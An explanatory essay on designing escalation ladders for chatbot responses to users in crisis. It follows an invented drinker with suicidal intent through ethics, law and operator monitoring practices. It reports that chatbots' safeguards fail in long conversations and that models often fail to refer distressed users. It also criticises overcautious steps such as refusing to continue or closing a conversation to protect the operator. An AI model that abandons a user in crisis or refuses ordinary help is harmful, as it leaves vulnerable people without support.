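# Escalation ladders for AI safety interventions that preserve user autonomy

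## What an escalation ladder is and whom it concerns

An escalation ladder is a set of responses to a person who may be in danger, ranked from least to most intrusive, with rules for moving between them. Crisis lines and psychiatric services have used such rankings for decades. Companies that run AI chatbots now need them too, because people tell chatbots about their heavy drinking, despair and plans to kill themselves, and somebody has to decide beforehand how the software and the company's staff will respond.

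An intervention is anything an AI system or its operator (the company running the service) does to protect someone's safety by changing what a user does or what happens to them. An escalation ladder arranges interventions as steps in order of intrusiveness, which is how far a step limits a person's choices, exposes private matters or goes ahead without consent. Asking how someone feels is at the bottom, and sending police to their home is near the top. An intervention the person has not agreed to, such as an unwanted police visit, is involuntary.

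If a ladder stops too low, someone may die whom a phone call would have saved. If it escalates too readily, strangers read private conversations, police turn up at the homes of people who were only venting, and users may learn to keep their troubles to themselves. The usual guide is the principle of the least restrictive alternative, which requires choosing, from the measures that would achieve a legitimate aim, the one that limits the person least.

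### One night, three messages

Neil, an invented user, is forty-four and lives alone. At 11:40 p.m. he tells a chatbot that he has drunk most of a bottle of vodka every night since the spring, and asks what this is doing to his liver. At 12:40 he writes that nothing is going to get better and he is tired of pretending. At 1:15 he writes that he is going to kill himself tonight and has what he needs in the flat.

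| What Neil has said | Responses that leave the choice with him | Responses that take some of it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He drinks heavily every night | Answer the question; ask how he feels about the drinking; warn that stopping suddenly can cause seizures; name an alcohol service | Refuse to go on until he agrees to see a doctor |
| He has lost hope | Ask directly whether he is thinking of suicide; ask whom he could ring; show a helpline number | Switch him to a more cautious model without asking; have staff read the conversation |
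| He plans to die tonight | Urge him to ring a helpline or emergency services; ask him to put the means out of reach; help him write to a friend | Withhold information about methods; alert a friend without asking him again; send an ambulance or the police |

Nobody can tell from the 11:40 message that the 1:15 message will follow, and by the time it does, the user may have confided in no one but the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts and hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She later died by suicide.

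### Who can act

Three parties on the operator's side can respond to Neil: the model he is talking to, the automated systems that scan the conversation, and the staff who read what those systems flag.

The model has little information beyond the text Neil types. It cannot see the bottle or hear him slur, though in ChatGPT it may also have notes from his earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If Neil had talked about suicide on Tuesday, the model could take that into account when he asked a bland question about medicines on Friday. On hard test cases that ran across several conversations, OpenAI measured a 39% improvement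 in safe responses on suicide and self-harm, but it did not publish the baseline.

The model can ask questions, listen, refuse to discuss methods, suggest a break, or give Neil a helpline number and press him to ring it. An ordinary chatbot cannot ring anyone for him. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

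Long conversations like Neil's are harder still. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its safeguards many messages later. Anthropic found a similar drop when it tested its Claude model Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer exchanges. The longer exchanges varied more in severity, so length may not account for the whole gap. Both companies have since replaced those models.

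On Claude.ai, a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, runs alongside Claude and scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. Anthropic's written protocol extends this to people seeking help for somebody else and to fiction with suicide as a major theme. When the classifier detects any of these, a banner with local helplines appears. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Neil can dismiss the banner without any consequence for his account, and no helpline receives his messages. The banner then does not reappear for about two hours. If it appeared at 12:40, when he wrote that nothing would get better, it would not return until about 2:40, so when he announced his plan at 1:15, only Claude's own reply could give him a helpline number.

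OpenAI's monitoring is broader. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing material with digital fingerprints of known harmful files), which OpenAI applies to users' behaviour as well as their words. These systems can refer cases to staff, and OpenAI also uses software to block unsafe replies and move sensitive conversations to safer models. But monitoring finds only what the operator looks for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators in ChatGPT's early years looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress.

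Human reviewers know the most about a flagged case and have the strongest powers. At OpenAI, they can read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns in the account over time, under confidentiality rules. They can dismiss the flag, send the case up for closer investigation or ban the user. In a few cases they can contact the police, or a friend or relative whom the user has named in advance through an optional feature called Trusted Contact. Anthropic's protocol gives staff a narrower role. Automated detections lead to the banner. For concerns that arrive by other routes, such as a report from another user, staff follow internal procedures and assess how specific and imminent the risk is.

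Neil loses some privacy when a person reviews his conversation, and the review takes time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets a target of under an hour for the reviews that precede a notice to a contact, so Neil's could last until 2:15 a.m. Other reviews may take longer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

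### How many people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this comes to about 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. By February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million. It gave no new share, but if the share had held steady, the number would be about 1.35 million people. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the 2025 data for its own estimate of more than a million.

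The figure is rough. It covers only explicit signs, so it misses people who hint. It also comes from detection software, which misses some real cases and flags some false ones, and OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, a small change in method can change the estimate a lot.

Rarity also makes flags unreliable, even when the detector is accurate. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are at risk, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly. Only about one flag in eight is right. That is tolerable for a helpline banner, and Anthropic states that it would rather offer support nobody needs than miss someone who could use it. It would be disastrous if each flag led to a police visit, because police would visit about seven people who were not at risk for every one who was.

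Human review is meant to close that gap, but spending five minutes on each of 1.2 million people a week would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 full-time reviewers, even with no false alarms. An operator with a small team therefore has to let software handle nearly every case and save its reviewers for very few.

### Autonomy, capacity and consent

Whether a step wrongs Neil depends largely on his autonomy, which is his authority to make decisions about his own life. A person keeps that authority even when they decide badly. The vodka may be wrecking Neil's liver, but whether to keep drinking it is still his decision, provided he is able to make it.

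That proviso is capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time the person has to make it. A person's capacity can differ between decisions and change within hours. At 11:40 Neil can probably weigh up his drinking. At 1:15, after drinking most of a bottle, he may be unable to weigh a decision about his own death but still able to say that he wants his sister told and his employer not told. By the next afternoon he may be able to weigh everything again. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the law in England and Wales, clinicians and courts must presume that an adult has capacity, and they may not conclude that someone lacks it merely because a decision is unwise.

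A doctor tests capacity by talking to the patient face to face, but a chatbot has only typed words, and a very drunk person can sometimes type coherently. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when OpenAI had them judge whether a model's replies in such conversations were desirable. They were rating the replies, not the users' capacity, but capacity is probably not much easier to judge from a transcript.

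Consent is permission from someone who has capacity, knows what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. Neil can give it at the time, by telling the chatbot to go ahead and help him write to his sister, or weeks earlier while sober. The terms of service he clicked through when he opened the account are a poor substitute, because he probably did not read them and could not have used the service without accepting them.

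### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin analysed paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. On that analysis, much of the ladder is not paternalistic. Asking a question interferes very little, and if Neil has just asked the chatbot to contact a friend, he has consented to the message. The dispute is about the steps that are paternalistic in Dworkin's sense.

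John Stuart Mill gave the standard example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Soft paternalists agree, but they allow interference only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, they think the bystander must let go. Hard paternalists think the bystander may sometimes keep hold of him, overriding a competent choice for the man's own good.

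Joel Feinberg gave the soft position its fullest defence in *Harm to Self* (1986). He argued that the graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. Death is as grave and irreversible as harm gets, and Neil at 1:15 is drunk, exhausted and in despair. A soft paternalist can therefore support quite forceful steps to get him through the night without claiming that anyone else has the right to manage his life.

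Dworkin went further in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*. He argued that rational people would agree in advance to some limited interference with their later choices, as insurance against irreversible decisions made under pressure, and he considered an enforced waiting period before suicide. But Neil never agreed to such interference, even if a rational person would have, and an operator that relies on imagined agreement can justify almost any step.

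In an acute crisis, the two views mostly recommend the same thing. They disagree about someone who is sober, has thought about dying for months and can explain why, and about Neil's drinking. A soft paternalist would make sure that Neil knows the risks of drinking and then leave the decision to him, unless addiction has made his choice less than voluntary. Whether addiction does this is contested. Operators who treat each dangerous choice as proof that the person cannot be thinking straight have become hard paternalists, even if they still use the language of soft paternalism. The rule against inferring incapacity from an unwise decision exists to prevent this.

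All of this assumes that the user is an adult. For users under 18 who are having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI has said that it will try to contact the parents and, if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities.

### Danger to other people

Suppose that at 1:15 Neil had written instead that he was about to go to his brother's house with a knife. His capacity would hardly matter any more. Even a sober and fully informed decision to stab his brother would give him no claim against interference, because his brother's life is at stake and his brother has not consented. This is Mill's harm principle, which even the firmest opponents of paternalism accept. There must still be evidence that the risk is imminent, meaning that Neil is likely to do serious harm very soon unless somebody acts, because a false alarm would invade his privacy and might lead to a frightening encounter with armed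 officers.

OpenAI's published rules follow this division. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might report imminent threats of serious physical harm to others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. In April 2026, it said that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others, and that ChatGPT directs users at risk of self-harm to seek emergency help in the most serious cases. So in the first version of Neil's night, ChatGPT would urge him to make the emergency call, and OpenAI has not said that it would make the call for him.

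Some messages involve a risk to both the user and other people. If Neil writes that he has run out of vodka and is driving to get more, he is a danger to himself and everyone else on the road. His right to drink himself ill does not entitle him to endanger other drivers, so an operator that classifies the message as self-harm will apply the wrong rule.

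## Ranking interventions and choosing the least restrictive that works

The top and bottom of an escalation ladder are easy to place, but the steps between them are harder to order. Public health and psychiatry each have a well-known ranking that an operator could borrow. Critics have found faults in both rankings, and those faults matter for chatbots too.

### From doing nothing to eliminating choice

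The public health ranking comes from *Public health* (2007), in which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, considered how far the state may go to make people healthier. The Council designed the eight rungs of its "intervention ladder" for governments, so some of the counterparts for Neil are only loose matches.

| Rung, from the bottom | Example from public health | A counterpart for Neil |
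| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing, or simply monitor | Watch how the situation develops | Answer the question about his liver and leave it there |
| Provide information | Campaign for people to eat more fruit and vegetables | Warn him that stopping suddenly can cause seizures |
| Enable choice | Offer a programme for quitting smoking | Find an alcohol service that is open tomorrow |
| Change the default | Serve a healthier side dish unless the diner asks for chips | Show a helpline banner unless he has turned it off |
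| Offer incentives | Give tax breaks on bicycles for commuting | Give him a free month if he keeps a drinking diary |
| Add disincentives | Tax cigarettes | Slow down the replies after midnight |
| Restrict choice | Take unhealthy ingredients out of food | Withhold information about suicide methods |
| Eliminate choice | Isolate infectious patients by force | Send police to take him to hospital |

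Policymakers need a stronger justification for each higher rung of the ladder. The Council also wanted a justification for doing nothing, since a country without speed or blood-alcohol limits may have more road deaths. It intended the ladder for comparing options and warned against treating it as a formula.

The ladder ranks policies by how much choice they leave people. Neil loses no options when staff read his conversation, so the reading would count as monitoring and sit at the very bottom, below a warning about seizures. The Council's revised ladder, in *Responding to public health threats* (2022), separates monitoring from doing nothing but still puts it below providing information. That order makes sense for tracking infections across a country, but much less for reading Neil's private account of wanting to die.

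### Whether the rungs hold

Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, criticised the ladder rung by rung. It ranks a cycle lane as more intrusive than an information campaign, although the lane takes nothing from anybody and gives people a new way to travel. It also ranks taxing tobacco above paying smokers to quit. Dawson saw no reason for this, since both push people in the same direction. He concluded that the order rests only on a vague sense that some measures are more restrictive than others.

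His larger complaint was that the Council claimed to care about several values, including fairness and effectiveness, but built a tool that ranks policies by liberty alone. A government that follows the ladder will start at the bottom and climb as each policy fails. Dawson's example was a country with rising alcohol use. There may be good evidence that information will change nothing, and a higher price would hurt the poor most. Shorter opening hours might be more effective and fairer, yet the ladder ranks them as more restrictive than the other two. He preferred the image of a sound engineer's mixing desk, where moving one slider usually means adjusting the others.

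Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, objected to the assumption that people have the most autonomy when everyone leaves them alone. They proposed a two-sided ladder, on which an intervention can add to a person's autonomy or take away from it, and argued that some interventions add to it even on John Stuart Mill's view of liberty. For example, the warning about seizures gives Neil more control over his life than silence would. Without it, he might pour the vodka away tomorrow and have a fit alone in his kitchen, which he would not have chosen.

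An operator could abuse the argument that keeping Neil alive adds to his autonomy by preserving his future choices. By that argument, a police visit also adds to his autonomy, and so does almost anything else that might keep him alive. The claim that a step adds to his autonomy is safest when the step gives him an option or a fact that he is free to ignore. A step he cannot refuse may still be right, but the operator should defend it as a justified restriction of his autonomy, not as a gain.

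Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, defended the ladder in two ways. The first is to read it with an "other things being equal" clause, comparing measures on effectiveness, fairness and well-being and using restrictiveness only to choose between those that do equally well. This answers Dawson's objection that only liberty counts, but it greatly narrows the ladder's role. The second is to change how restrictiveness is measured. Counting lost options treats the freedom to look after one's children as equal to the freedom to choose between two identical washing liquids, so Byskov would instead consider which freedoms a measure affects and how much they matter to the person. Isolation, for instance, is a heavier burden on a disabled person who depends on relatives for care than on someone who can manage alone.

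This approach suits Neil's case better than counting options does. Closing his conversation removes one option out of thousands, but at 1:15 it may be the only one he is using. The drawback is that somebody must decide which freedoms matter, and an operator that decides this for Neil is already moving towards managing his life. When there is time, the operator should ask him.

Given these arguments, the ladder is still useful as a checklist of things to consider, but not as a measuring tool. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics no longer uses it as one, if it ever did. The Council's 2022 version has no rungs for incentives and disincentives, and the Council expects good policies to combine several rungs. It also lists the severity of the harm, the certainty of the evidence and the views of the people affected among the things to weigh.

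One of Dawson's worries remains. He observed that Britain's coalition government had used the ladder to justify voluntary deals with industry and a reliance on information. Mild measures are usually cheap, so an organisation can choose them to save money and say it is respecting liberty. They also require more effort from the person, as CEBM, Oxford University's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, pointed out in discussing tobacco policy: a smoke-free pub protects everyone in it, while a health warning works only on people who read it and act. *The impact of interventions to promote healthier ready‐to‐eat meals*, a systematic review, found that policymakers had mostly tried the lower rungs and that these were probably less effective and less fair, although it had very little evidence about the higher ones. A helpline number is a mild intervention, but to use it Neil has to find his phone,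 dial and explain himself to a stranger after drinking most of a bottle of vodka, and he may not manage that.

### From persuasion to compulsion

In 2008 the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked the pressures clinicians put on patients reluctant to accept treatment. Their ranking is a closer model for a conversation because it concerns what one party says to another.

Persuasion is the mildest and appeals to the patient's reason. With Neil it would mean explaining what the drinking is doing to him and discussing his objections. Next comes interpersonal leverage, which works through a relationship, as when a patient agrees to take a medicine because she does not want to disappoint a nurse she likes. A companion chatbot would be using this kind of leverage if it told Neil how sad it would be to lose him. Above that are inducements, which offer something extra for agreeing,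 and then threats. At the top is compulsion, where treatment goes ahead whatever the patient decides.

It is important to distinguish inducements from threats, since both have the form "if you do this, I will do that". In *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment*, Khalid and Brendel (2024) traced the test for telling them apart to the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. A proposal is a threat, and therefore coercive, if refusing it would leave the patient worse off than some moral baseline, roughly what the patient is already entitled to. Offering a patient a gift voucher for attending an appointment is an inducement, because nobody owed her the voucher. Telling her that she will lose her housing if she doesn't attend is a threat, provided she has a right to the housing.

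Suppose the chatbot tells Neil that it won't go on talking until he agrees to see a doctor. This is a threat if he is entitled to the conversation, and a condition attached to a favour if he isn't. Nobody has settled whether a chatbot company owes its users continued conversation. At 11:40 the case for an entitlement is weak, because Neil has asked one question and could look up the answer elsewhere. By 1:15 he has spent an hour and a half confiding in the chatbot at the company's invitation, and it is hard to see the demand as anything milder than a threat.

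*When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, a reply to Szmukler and Appelbaum, argues that their test pays too little attention to context and to the imbalance of power between staff and patients. It relies on counterexamples and does not dispute that some pressures are heavier than others. The same imbalance exists here. An operator can read Neil's messages, close his account or contact the police, while Neil can do little to the operator. If he knows this, even "Would you like me to tell someone?" may sound like a warning, so a step cannot be ranked by its wording alone.

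Szmukler's later chapter *‘Coercive’ Measures* added deception and exploitation to a rough order of moral seriousness. Including deception makes the ranking more useful for chatbots. If an operator assured Neil that nobody else could see his messages when its staff were reading them, he would have a serious complaint, even though the operator had not removed any of his options or threatened him.

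### Five ways to intrude

Both rankings fall short because they reduce intrusiveness to a single scale. A step can limit Neil's choices, expose private matters, go ahead without his consent, have effects that nobody can undo, or give the information to someone whose knowing it will change his life. It can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, separated some of them. They argued that a policy that limits autonomy should be the least restrictive available, one that invades privacy should be the least intrusive, and officials who have to break a confidence should disclose only what is needed, to as few people as possible.

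Take three steps that an operator might consider at 1:15.

| | Close the conversation | Tell the friend he nominated | Have staff read the chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | Takes away the conversation he is in | Leaves his options open, unless the friend arrives and intervenes | Leaves his options open |
| Privacy | Exposes nothing | Reveals that he may be in danger | Reveals everything he has typed |
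| Consent | None | Given earlier, when he named the friend | At most, the terms of service |
| Reversibility | He can start again, but may not | The friend cannot unlearn it | Staff cannot unlearn it either, though they can delete their notes |
| Who learns of it | Nobody | Somebody he will see again | Strangers bound by confidentiality |

One step is clearly less intrusive than another if it is no worse on any of the five counts and better on at least one. By that standard, no two of these three steps can be ranked. Closing the conversation protects Neil's privacy completely, but it takes more choice from him than the other two. The message to his friend has his consent and may reveal very little, but it goes to someone he will have to face next week. Staff see far more than the friend, but Neil will never meet them.

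This arrangement is a partial order, in which some pairs of steps have a definite order and others have none. An operator could force the steps onto one scale by weighting each dimension and adding up the scores, but the weights would differ from person to person. One user would rather have strangers read everything than have his mother learn anything, while another would much prefer a call from his mother. A single published order will be wrong for one of them, which is a strong reason to let users state their preferences while they are well.

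Different versions of the same step are much easier to rank. A message that asks the friend to ring Neil tonight is milder than one with his transcript attached. Reviewers who open only the flagged exchange intrude less than reviewers who read six months of chats. Telling Neil about an alert as it goes out is better than letting him find out from the friend. In each pair, the milder version is at least as good on all five counts. Operators could do more for users by reducing what each step reveals than by spending months arguing about whether reading a chat is worse than closing it.

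One step can also include another. OpenAI's staff review a case before its Trusted Contact feature sends a notice, so telling the friend means having strangers read the chat. Someone who nominated a friend agreed to the notice, but may not have thought about the staff review.

### The lifeguard's order

Lifesaving courses teach a ladder that looks similar but ranks its steps by how dangerous they are for the rescuer. A rescuer should first call to the swimmer, then reach out with a pole, throw a rope, row out, and get into the water only as a last resort, since a panicking swimmer can drown the person who comes to help. The swimmer almost certainly wants to be rescued and does not care whether it is by pole or by boat.

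Chatbot operators face risks of their own, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and the cost of reviewers, and a ladder designed to reduce those risks can be mistaken for one designed to protect the user's freedom. Closing the conversation suits the operator very well because it is quick, costs nothing and prevents the model from writing anything more that could be used in court. But Neil would lose the only party he has told. When an operator calls a step cautious, it is worth asking whom the step protects.

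### From teachers' memberships to Catherine Lake

Under the principle of the least restrictive alternative, an operator that has ranked its interventions chooses the least restrictive one that works. American courts developed the principle in cases about free speech and association before applying it to psychiatric patients. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Arkansas law that required teachers in state schools and colleges to list, under oath, every organisation they had belonged to or paid in the previous five years. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case, the law was meant to rid schools of teachers who belonged to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

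The U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that required teachers to list the groups they belonged to. The court accepted that a state may check whether its teachers are fit to teach, but reasoned that even a legitimate aim does not justify a sweeping restriction of basic liberties when a narrower measure would serve. The judges thought disclosure would put heavy pressure on teachers to avoid unpopular groups even if only their employers saw the lists, and more pressure if the public did. So the principle has applied since its early days to what information people must disclose and who sees it.

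Six years later, in *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit applied similar reasoning to the case of Catherine Lake, a patient at Saint Elizabeths mental hospital who had a form of senile dementia. A policeman had found her, aged sixty, wandering in Washington in September 1962. A psychiatrist testified that she wandered but was no danger to others and would not deliberately hurt herself. She had once been missing for about 32 hours and had come back with a minor injury, which she blamed on boys who had chased her. The psychiatrist had no objection to a nursing home or any other place with supervision.

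The judges voted five to four to send the case back to the trial court, with orders to look for something less restrictive than the hospital. Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote that confining people for their own safety "should not go beyond what is necessary for their protection". He suggested visiting nurses, day care, foster care, welfare payments for a private home, and an identity card so that the police could take Lake home. He also made the government responsible for the search, because Lake was poor and could not find out what was available.

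Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, dissented. He wrote that Lake had asked to be released and had never asked for a survey of the city's social services, which a court was unfit to conduct anyway. He thought it foolish to send a confused woman who had already been molested back onto the streets with a name tag.

In *Lake v. Cameron* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia searched for an alternative to Lake's closed ward but found none, so she stayed there. The court heard from the hospital and the city's health and welfare departments over three days. Judge Leonard Walsh held that Lake needed constant supervision, and that any alternative had to supervise her as closely as the ward did. This ruled out the identity card, the visiting nurses and the day care. The hospital did not put patients who wandered into its foster homes, the city's home for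 the aged could not keep anyone in, and there was not enough public money for a private nursing home. A welfare official testified that people with similar diagnoses were living in nursing and foster homes at public expense, but Walsh gave this little weight because she was not speaking about Lake in particular.

The shortage of alternatives and the court's aim decided the outcome. If the court had set out to keep Lake reasonably safe, an ordinary care home might have been enough. Once the aim became supervision equal to that of a closed ward, hardly anything except a closed ward could meet it. Dawson makes the same complaint about the principle in general, that an official who wants a harsher measure can get it by redefining the goal.

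### Writing the principle down

Under section 1(6) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone acting on behalf of a person who lacks capacity must first consider whether they could achieve the purpose as effectively in a way that is less restrictive of the person's rights and freedom of action. Because the alternative must work as effectively, nobody has to accept a worse result for the sake of a milder method. The duty is only to consider the alternative, although someone who ignored an obvious one would struggle to show that they had considered it.

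Childress and colleagues, writing about American public health, made the principle part of a longer test. A measure that overrides someone's liberty or privacy must be likely to work, be necessary, infringe on people as little as possible, and have benefits that outweigh what it overrides. Officials should also explain it publicly, including to those it affects. Childress and colleagues illustrated necessity with tuberculosis treatment. If paying patients to finish it works as well as locking them up, the payments take priority. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (Allen and Selgelid, 2017) argued that necessity and least infringement are one condition, since a measure is unnecessary exactly when a less infringing one would do the same job.

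They also showed that this condition settles little when it applies only to equally effective measures. For example, an education campaign might yield 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of moral cost, and a quarantine 20 for 10. The campaign has a much better ratio of benefit to cost, but the quarantine has a slightly larger surplus, 10 against 9. The condition favours neither, because they are not equally effective.

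For an operator this is a serious gap, since nobody knows whether a helpline number and a message to a friend work equally well for a given user. A more usable version replaces "equally effective" with "effective enough":

- Let *M* be the set of measures the operator could take, and *e(m)* the chance that measure *m* achieves a legitimate aim.
- Set a threshold *t*, the lowest chance of success that is acceptable given what is at stake.
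- Discard every measure for which *e(m)* is below *t*.
- From those left, choose one for which no other remaining measure is less intrusive.

For example, suppose that at 1:15, repeating a helpline number gives Neil a 50% chance of being safe in the morning, helping him ring his sister gives 85%, and sending an ambulance gives 90%. The call is milder than the ambulance because he agrees to it, and a disclosure he chooses to make does not intrude on him. The operator should help him make the call if the threshold is 80%, but at 88% only the ambulance qualifies. A rule that compared only equally effective measures could not rank the call against the ambulance, because their chances of keeping him safe differ.

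Setting the threshold involves much of the moral judgment, so an operator should write it down before an emergency, when it doesn't have to justify itself to a particular user. Some measures can't be ranked against each other by intrusiveness, so choosing the least intrusive may still leave several options. The operator can then ask Neil which he prefers.

Measures can be combined too. Allen and Selgelid thought that the principle should compare only measures that serve the same purpose, because otherwise it would forbid sensible combinations such as quarantine and extra medicine. Getting the means of suicide out of Neil's reach and getting his sister to come over serve different purposes, so doing one is no reason to leave out the other.

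### Must the milder steps fail first?

People often take the least restrictive alternative to mean that nobody may take a forceful step until every milder one has been tried and has failed, which might be called the exhaustion rule. Dawson found both this version and a weaker one among public health ethicists. The legal scholar Lawrence Gostin asks officials to choose the measure that best achieves their objective with the least intrusion, and does not ask them to accept second-best results. Ross Upshur, a Canadian physician and ethicist, wrote that more coercive methods should wait until less coercive ones have failed. American crisis centres on the 988 line follow a rule of least invasive intervention, which raises the same question of whether milder steps must be tried first.

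At 11:40 the operator can follow either version of the rule with the same result. The legitimate aim is for Neil to understand the risks and know where to get help, and a plain answer that names an alcohol service achieves it. Refusing to continue until he agrees to see a doctor would break both versions.

Trying milder measures first does not entitle an operator to use a stronger one, though the exhaustion rule can make it seem that way. Suppose Neil reads the advice and keeps drinking for another six months. An operator could record that information had failed, then encouragement, and conclude that it was now entitled to write to his sister. But the advice has failed only if the aim was to stop him drinking, and the operator has no right to set that aim while Neil has capacity.

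When he writes at 12:40 that nothing will get better, the operator needs to know whether he is thinking of suicide. Asking him directly is quicker than having a reviewer look for clues in his older chats, and it exposes nothing, so the versions agree again.

They diverge at 1:15. Under the exhaustion rule, the operator would have to urge Neil to ring a helpline and see whether he does, then suggest he contact a friend and see whether he does that, and then have staff review the chat, which might take most of an hour. A chatbot can't easily tell whether any of these steps has worked, and for some of them the only proof of failure would be Neil's death. If he stops typing, he may be dying, asleep, or on the phone to a counsellor.

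The sequence could also be more intrusive overall than a single well-chosen step. By two in the morning, the operator might have sent Neil a string of helpline messages, had a reviewer read his chats, alerted his friend and finally called the police, when an early call to his sister would have spared him most of this. Under the weaker version, the operator can skip the steps that are unlikely to work in time and start with the mildest of the rest.

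The debate over banning artificial trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, was about the same point. As Allen and Selgelid recount, David Resnik argued that labels and education might work as well as a ban, so a ban might not be necessary. James Wilson and Angus Dawson answered that many people would probably die while officials waited to find out. Allen and Selgelid call such losses "forgone benefits" and think anyone who wants to delay an effective measure should have to justify those losses.

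The exhaustion rule still has merit. A company can easily write in a file that a milder step would not have worked, especially if it finds the strong step cheaper or legally safer. Trying the milder step produces evidence, and sometimes it works when nobody expected it to. Childress and colleagues took a middle position, in which those who favour coercion must believe in good faith that it is necessary and give reasons that others can check, but in many contexts need not try the alternatives first. Allen and Selgelid object to placing the burden of proof on one side only, because delay also harms people.

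How strictly an operator requires milder steps first should probably depend on how much harm waiting could do. Neil's drinking will still be a problem next week, so the operator can insist on trying milder steps first, as in stepped care. If someone plans suicide tonight, the operator should accept a reasoned judgement that milder steps would come too late, and record the reasons. How much risk justifies skipping a step is a separate calculation.

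### When there is nothing milder

If the hospital is the only place that will take Catherine Lake, then it is the least restrictive alternative, and the principle seems to have achieved nothing beyond some hearings. Judge Walsh came close to admitting this in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia: "While this inquiry has shown the need, it has not shown the availability." Wilson and Dawson raised a related objection in the trans fat debate, arguing that the principle is superfluous. By the time officials have worked out which policies best balance benefits and drawbacks, they have already taken liberty into account, so the principle is useful only for breaking ties.

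The objection that the least-restrictive principle is superfluous is the weaker of the two. Calling an ambulance for Neil may do far more good than harm compared with doing nothing, yet be unnecessary if his sister is already on the stairs. Someone who asks only whether an ambulance would do more good than harm won't discover that it is unnecessary. Comparing every possible measure would reveal this, but people under pressure rarely do so, and the principle requires them to at least look for milder options.

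The lack of alternatives is a harder problem. Part of the answer is that even the least restrictive measure can be too restrictive. Judge J. Skelly Wright of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit agreed with Bazelon, but wrote separately that nothing in the record could justify confining Lake full-time against her will, whatever the search for alternatives turned up. Her forgetfulness and tendency to wander were not enough. In Childress and colleagues' terms, her confinement might have been necessary for complete safety and still disproportionate. Likewise, if the only way to stop Neil drinking were to have him locked up, it would be right to let him drink.

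This limit helps less at 1:15, when his life is at stake and proportion allows a great deal. It then matters why the operator has so few options. Walsh could not create a nursing home, but an operator chooses which interventions to build. A company that has built only a helpline banner and a procedure for calling the police cannot excuse itself at 1:15 by saying that the police were the mildest step that would work. It had months to build a way of reaching a friend, or to arrange for a trained counsellor to join the chat. OpenAI built one such middle step, its Trusted Contact feature.

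Even when only one step is left, some ways of taking it are milder than others. Suppose somebody has to go to Neil's flat tonight and his sister is abroad. The operator can ask for an ambulance instead of armed officers where the local service allows it, share his address and the immediate danger but not what he has confided about his drinking over six months, and tell him who is coming and why.

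## Raising a concern while leaving the choice with the person

Suppose Neil asks a chatbot what a bottle of vodka a night is doing to his liver, but doesn't ask for help to stop drinking. The chatbot could only answer the question, or it could tell him that he is an alcoholic and has to see a doctor. Motivational interviewing falls between these two responses. It is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. It belongs near the bottom of an escalation ladder because it raises the concern openly, takes no options away and involves nobody else.

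### Letting the client make the argument

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) traces the method to an unexpected finding in a trial of behaviour therapy for problem drinkers. The psychologist William Miller had trained nine counsellors for the trial, and three supervisors observed them and ranked them by how much empathy they showed. The ranking accounted for two thirds of the variation in how much clients were drinking six months later, and the choice of behaviour therapy mattered far less. With only nine counsellors, the exact figure deserves little trust, but the finding led Miller to focus on how counsellors talk.

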